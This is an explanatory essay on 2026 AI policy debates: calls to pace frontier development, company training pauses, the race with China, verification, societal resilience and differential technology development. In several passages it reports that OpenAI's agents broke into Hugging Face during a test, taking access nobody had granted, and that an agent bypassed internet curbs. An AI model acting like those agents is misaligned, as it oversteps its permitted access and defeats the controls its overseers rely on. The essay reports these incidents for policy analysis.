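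*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for slower progress. Amodei had come to this view because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China. He believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported him.

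OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their own work, but each pause covered only part of what the company was doing:

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs to test safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Safety and security work, and training of weaker models |
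| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Small-scale research, and most use of existing models |

OpenAI's September pause also covered tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively. But by the end of November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for self-improvement.

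Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

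*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay and set out five principles for legislation. Three would make risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators compulsory. The other two would slow development directly. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Officials could also block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power, but he has not suggested any values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

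Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, a 14-day wait holds back assistants that can handle tasks about 9 per cent longer, compared with about 78 per cent longer for a 90-day wait. The short wait does little to slow research, but it gives people some time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

### Suspicion of the companies' motives

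Some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and on the day he announced the six-week delay they rose by about 8 per cent in early trading. One day's price proves little, but investors evidently did not panic. Some also suspect that the companies want rules only they can afford to follow. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei would let the leading companies write the rules and then shut others out.

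Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence than either suspicion. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. He says it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. Bullock admires Amodei's second essay but expects the company to keep opposing strong laws, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

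Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Anthropic's draft bill did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to put the ideas on pacing into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this reply and finds it inadequate because a lobbyist's first draft normally asks for more than he expects to get. Amodei now wants federal law to let states go further. As a test, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

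A proposal can be self-interested and still good, but some critics think Amodei's is too weak on its merits. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI says that nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that officials cannot reliably tell which models are dangerous, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous development with official permission. Their objection applies to any ceiling that rises when a developer presents evidence. It applies less to a limit on AI labour, because a nine-month wait does not require anyone to judge the model correctly.

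### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

The most common objection is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

ChinaTalk questions the assumption that Chinese laboratories would keep up their present speed. It estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The research group Epoch AI compared the release dates of similar models and found an average gap of about seven months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the American lead from computing power instead. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should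 put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

If that is right, slower American progress would leave China with less to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories holding back each model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

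Limits on inputs are riskier for the American lead. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. The table shows roughly where the lead would settle if American laboratories devoted less computing power to research while Chinese laboratories kept all of theirs:

| American research computing, compared with now | Lead if China cannot follow | Lead if following recovers half |
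|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 10 months | 5 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 2 months | 1 month |

Giving up half would shorten the present lead by less than two months. But cutting capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of a company's computing power, as in Lifland and colleagues' example, would almost eliminate the lead. So ChinaTalk's reassurance applies much better to moderate limits than to severe ones.

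The estimates behind the table are also shaky, partly because evidence on distillation is scarce. The ChinaTalk article suggests that the true gap may be about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. It also suggests that Chinese laboratories may make up more than 6.5 months by following American ones, since they can buy training data cheaply once it is no longer new, steal models, and pick up research ideas. If both adjustments are right, China would be about 16 months behind without following, which is more than its shortage of computing power explains.

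One counterargument is that Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and American companies can adopt Chinese discoveries. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown by American companies would no longer hold China back.

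Export controls could increase the lead too. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for many overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use for its most advanced models. By the arithmetic in the table, losing all the rentals would add only one or two months to the lead that China's chip shortage creates, so the six months in the title depends on other assumptions. Even so, the controls are already having an effect. The Chinese developer Zhipu may have to postpone its next flagship model from November to early 2027 or later, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Enforcement is uncertain, and Hindustan Times' *America's new chip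 controls will hit China's AI industry hard* suggests that middlemen may rent computing power in other countries instead.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. China's government has said since 2023 that it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run newspaper Global Times called the American debate an attempt to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Amodei's plan gives them some reason for suspicion, because he wants stricter controls on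 chips for China as well as cooperation on safety. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't restrict development.

The risk of losing its lead to China is a good reason for the United States not to stop for years on its own, but a poor reason to refuse a six-week delay or safety rules that would slow it by less than its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar point in 2025. It put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold and argued that the cost of safety rules was too small to matter in comparison.

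The objection may still win politically. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei himself argues that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Unless somebody names a figure in advance, a politician who agrees with him can always say the lead is still too small.

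### Sudden jumps, closed markets and hidden cheating

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. While training was limited, companies might keep buying chips and researchers might keep improving their methods. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every six months and it normally trains a new model each time. After a two-year pause, it would train its next model with 16 times as much computing power as its last, and testers would have had no models in between to learn from.

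Something like this may have happened at OpenAI without any legal limit. Its perplexity score barely improved for almost three years, then improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurements.

However large the jump, the company would normally only catch up to where it would have been without the pause, and safety researchers would have had two more years to work. Companies that cannot train bigger models also have less reason to buy chips. The danger is greatest if a court or a new government ends a limit overnight, so a law should specify beforehand how the limit will rise. In the example, officials could let the first new model use twice as much computing power as the last one, then test it before allowing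 another doubling.

The risk that limits would entrench today's leaders depends on the type of limit. A ceiling on capability holds back the leaders first, while everyone below it can catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was holding back its own. Limits on inputs are more likely to protect incumbents, because a company with a million chips can do useful research with 5 per cent of them, unlike a new company with a thousand, though officials could exempt small developers. An agreement between rivals to slow down together might also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

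Verification is easier within one country than between two. Auditors inside American companies could read the logs of what the chips are doing, as bank supervisors read a bank's accounts. They would need to catch only cheating on a scale large enough to produce a more capable model. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and auditors at every company could tell it whether they do.

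An international limit would work only if China admitted similar inspectors, because satellites cannot show what chips are doing. Each government would fear that the other's inspectors were spies. A cap on the number of advanced chips would be easier to verify than a ceiling on capability because few factories can make such chips, although smuggling already undermines the American controls. A strict international ceiling therefore looks hard to verify at present, but a treaty could start by limiting things that inspectors can count, such as chips.

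### Who may decide

Altman says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would agree on the standards among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The companies understand the technology best, but they are unelected and profit from building more capable AI.

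Amodei wants Congress to set the principles and give a qualified agency the power to block models. Le Pogam objects that Amodei focuses closely on making AI behave well without considering how to make officials do the same. An agency that could stop any frontier model could also favour a president's friends. Lifland and colleagues concede that judgments of risk are especially easy to abuse in this way, which is an argument for simpler limits that courts can review, such as a fixed waiting period.

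Opinion surveys suggest that Americans want caution, but the answers depend on the choices offered. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed even with fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, which is popular on its own, and did not mention any drawback of slower development. About four in five people in the same survey thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries, so respondents might disagree sharply about a limit that reduced the American lead.

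The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, published a survey of 2,000 American adults along with its statement. In the survey, 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64 per cent combines people who want to wait with people who never want it built, and these two groups would disagree once there was convincing evidence of safety.

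Elections are a firmer basis for a decision than surveys because they give someone the authority to act. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the result is not a mandate for any particular limit on AI, because voters were choosing on many issues at once and the party's proposals range from audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

People outside the United States had no vote, though a catastrophe would affect them too. Some of their governments could use their role in the chip supply to insist on a say. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips.

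## Making society more resilient and building protections first

A limit on AI companies can fail if one of them cheats, if somebody steals a model, or if a developer publishes a model's weights, which nobody can take back. Some people would put most of the effort into protecting the possible victims. They want software that is harder to break into, DNA suppliers that refuse dangerous orders, and hospitals that can keep working without their computers. These measures build resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm from any source. A related idea is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

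### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Their argument excludes military AI and has three main premises.

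A capable AI system is not necessarily useful in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam tests memorised knowledge more than the skills lawyers need at work. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted it.

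The second premise is that even useful products spread slowly. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much from it.

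The third is that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. People get power from tools, including AI, so an advanced AI would face people who have AI themselves. They also think chance matters so much in some fields that extra intelligence would hardly help. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments in which a chatbot persuades people to give to charity are weak evidence against the prediction about persuasion, since people often give willingly.

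If this is right, the danger comes mainly from how people use AI, and there are many places to intervene. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so a safeguard inside the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and browser warnings work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for restricting who may have powerful AI, because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also fear that if everyone relied on a few models, a single flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

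They do not ask policymakers to bet on their forecast. Since nobody has well-founded odds of an AI catastrophe, they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the forecast turns out to be wrong. They think three groups of measures pass this test:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building up the knowledge that later decisions need, through research, technical staff in government and disclosure by developers;
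- preparing for specific dangers with early warning systems, better defences, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

A fourth group of measures, which includes publishing models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but that is a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public.

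### How the argument has fared since

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the economic half of the argument that AI is a normal technology, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. But he thought AI's unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

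Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow adoption does not hold back attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these things it does, the stronger the reasons they want for it. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so they think restrictions gain only a few months before governments have to tighten them. They do accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders some of that time.

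The Hugging Face breach two months later damaged a different part of the argument. *AI as Normal Technology* assumes that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had entrusted to them, and they did so during a test, before there was any product to adopt. However, Hugging Face's defence of its own servers is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

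Adoption is also faster inside AI companies, which use their own models before releasing them. This matters for the main objection from forecasters, which is that AI will start improving itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years and produce systems to which the supposed limits no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of AI research to grow gradually. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with either view.

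People with different forecasts for AI often support the same resilience measures. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay critical of the whole framework, suggests that the framework's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal, which makes it more urgent to keep defences ahead of attackers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from national rivalry and argues that resilience should be a core part of any country's strategy for competing in AI.

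### Getting the protections first

In *Existential risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) define it as looking across a set of technologies for chances to reduce a particular risk by changing which arrives first. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, divides protective technologies into three kinds. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

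| Kind | What it does | Earlier example | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Codes that lock nuclear weapons | Training that makes models follow instructions reliably |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology's core | Seat belts and airbags | Tools that find and repair flaws in software |
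| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar power in place of coal | A specialised system for chemists in place of a general one |

Protections added after a technology is already in use may not work. American officials began fitting locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but officers resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but changing the order in which technologies arrive still makes a great difference. Sandberg points out that people could have discovered vaccination before they began crossing oceans, which would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

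Speeding something up is also easier to organise than stopping it, because one funder can be enough to start a protective project, while one developer who refuses to stop can defeat a ban. Early spending can also make the resulting technology cheap. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11 per cent of its original price.

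The difficulty with this approach is knowing which technologies protect people. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks the approach works best where a protection acts directly on the danger, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the approach is more useful for choosing among kinds of AI research than for judging AI as a whole. One way to make such a choice is to set aside computing power for safety research.

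Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a variant called d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he calls for technologies that protect people without concentrating power in a small elite. Mass surveillance might prevent attacks, but it would concentrate power in this way. Cleaner indoor air meets Buterin's criteria because it reduces infections from both natural and engineered germs and gives nobody control over anyone else.

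### A head start for defenders

A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and the programmers who repair the flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs. Programmers repair ten a day, and each repair takes another 30 days to reach users. If attackers get the model on the same day as the programmers, they can exploit each flaw for 80 days on average, for a total of 80,000 flaw-days. If the programmers get it 90 days earlier, users already have 600 of the repairs when the attackers start. Attackers can exploit the other 400 flaws for 20 days on average, for a total of 8,000 flaw-days.

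| Repairs per day | No head start | 30 days' head start | 90 days' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80,000 flaw-days | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 280,000 flaw-days | 250,000 | 194,000 |

A 90-day head start removes 90 per cent of the exposure if repairs are fast, but only about 31 per cent if they are slow. When repairs are slow, giving programmers early access achieves little unless somebody also pays for more programmers or better repair tools.

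Totals like these make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a hospital's programs contain ten of the flaws, then even with fast repairs and a 90-day head start, at least one will almost certainly still be open when attackers get the model. The hospital's period of exposure does shrink from about four months to one. But attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old version, so the 30 days before users install a repair are especially dangerous. Giving more organisations early access also creates more places from which the model could leak.

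Anthropic has tried this approach with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. Fixing the flaws proved harder than finding them. *Holy Mythos*, a newsletter article from April 2026, reported that programmers had fully repaired less than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found, though some may not have been real and the work had only just begun. But the same article described Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning.

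According to Drishtikone's blog post *Mythos Storm and the Coming Convergence Vector*, operators of power grids, water supplies and health services joined the programme in a second phase. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small public agencies lack the staff to use them. Anthropic could move employees from other work to repair its own systems, but schools have no staff to reassign to such repairs.

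### Measures already in use

Several other protections are past the stage of proposals, though their record is mixed:

- Automatic repair of software. In the final of a US defence agency's contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.
- Screening of DNA orders. Many suppliers check what customers order against lists of dangerous sequences. In a test run from MIT, researchers disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025 a team led from Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins to slip past the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.
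- Incident reporting. American pilots have reported their mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, which lets airlines learn from accidents that almost happened. The European and Californian duties to report AI incidents are much newer and cover only serious ones.
- Backup systems. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. In 2017 malicious software wiped the shipping company Maersk's network. The company rebuilt 45,000 computers in ten days, but only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one vital server offline and intact.

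None of this proves that the same measures would stop a skilled attacker with a frontier model. The DNA tests are the most informative because researchers deliberately attacked a defence, found a gap and narrowed it.

### Where defences run out

Tools that find flaws are equally useful to attackers and defenders. *Beyond Defensive Technology* discusses whether engineers could design technologies that work only when used for defence. Nobody has managed that for a general-purpose model, so companies control who gets these models first. But early access also restricts who may have the technology, so the disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is over how long the restriction should last and who should decide.

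Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise also counts against their remedy. If organisations take decades to adopt new technology, hospitals and power companies will be slow to adopt AI defences, and attackers will not wait for them. The best reply is that a few suppliers can protect millions of people who do nothing themselves. Browser makers send out security fixes automatically, and a DNA supplier's screening protects people who have never heard of the company. That reply does not cover old hospital equipment and power stations, which may run the same software for 20 years. Replacing that software takes public money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is poor at providing either. They would rather fix that weakness than give the president wider powers over AI companies, because every later technology will need the same skills.

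The most serious limit of resilience is that it cannot help after a harm from which nobody recovers. Bostrom's 2002 paper argues that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks, and extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it. Resilience can still help if the catastrophe starts small. The same paper recommends disease monitoring, stockpiled antidotes and quarantine rehearsals, because the measures that contain an ordinary epidemic would also reduce the risk of one that kills everybody.

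That reply is much weaker against an AI that deliberately opposes people, because it could look for whichever defence they had neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stronger defences would obstruct a misaligned system just as they obstruct criminals. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. Research might also show that the danger is real, and by then the defences might not be ready.

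Buterin is among the most enthusiastic advocates of defence, but Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he also wants legal liability for AI's users and developers, and the ability to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware in an emergency. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, but it would work only if manufacturers had already built the controls into the chips.
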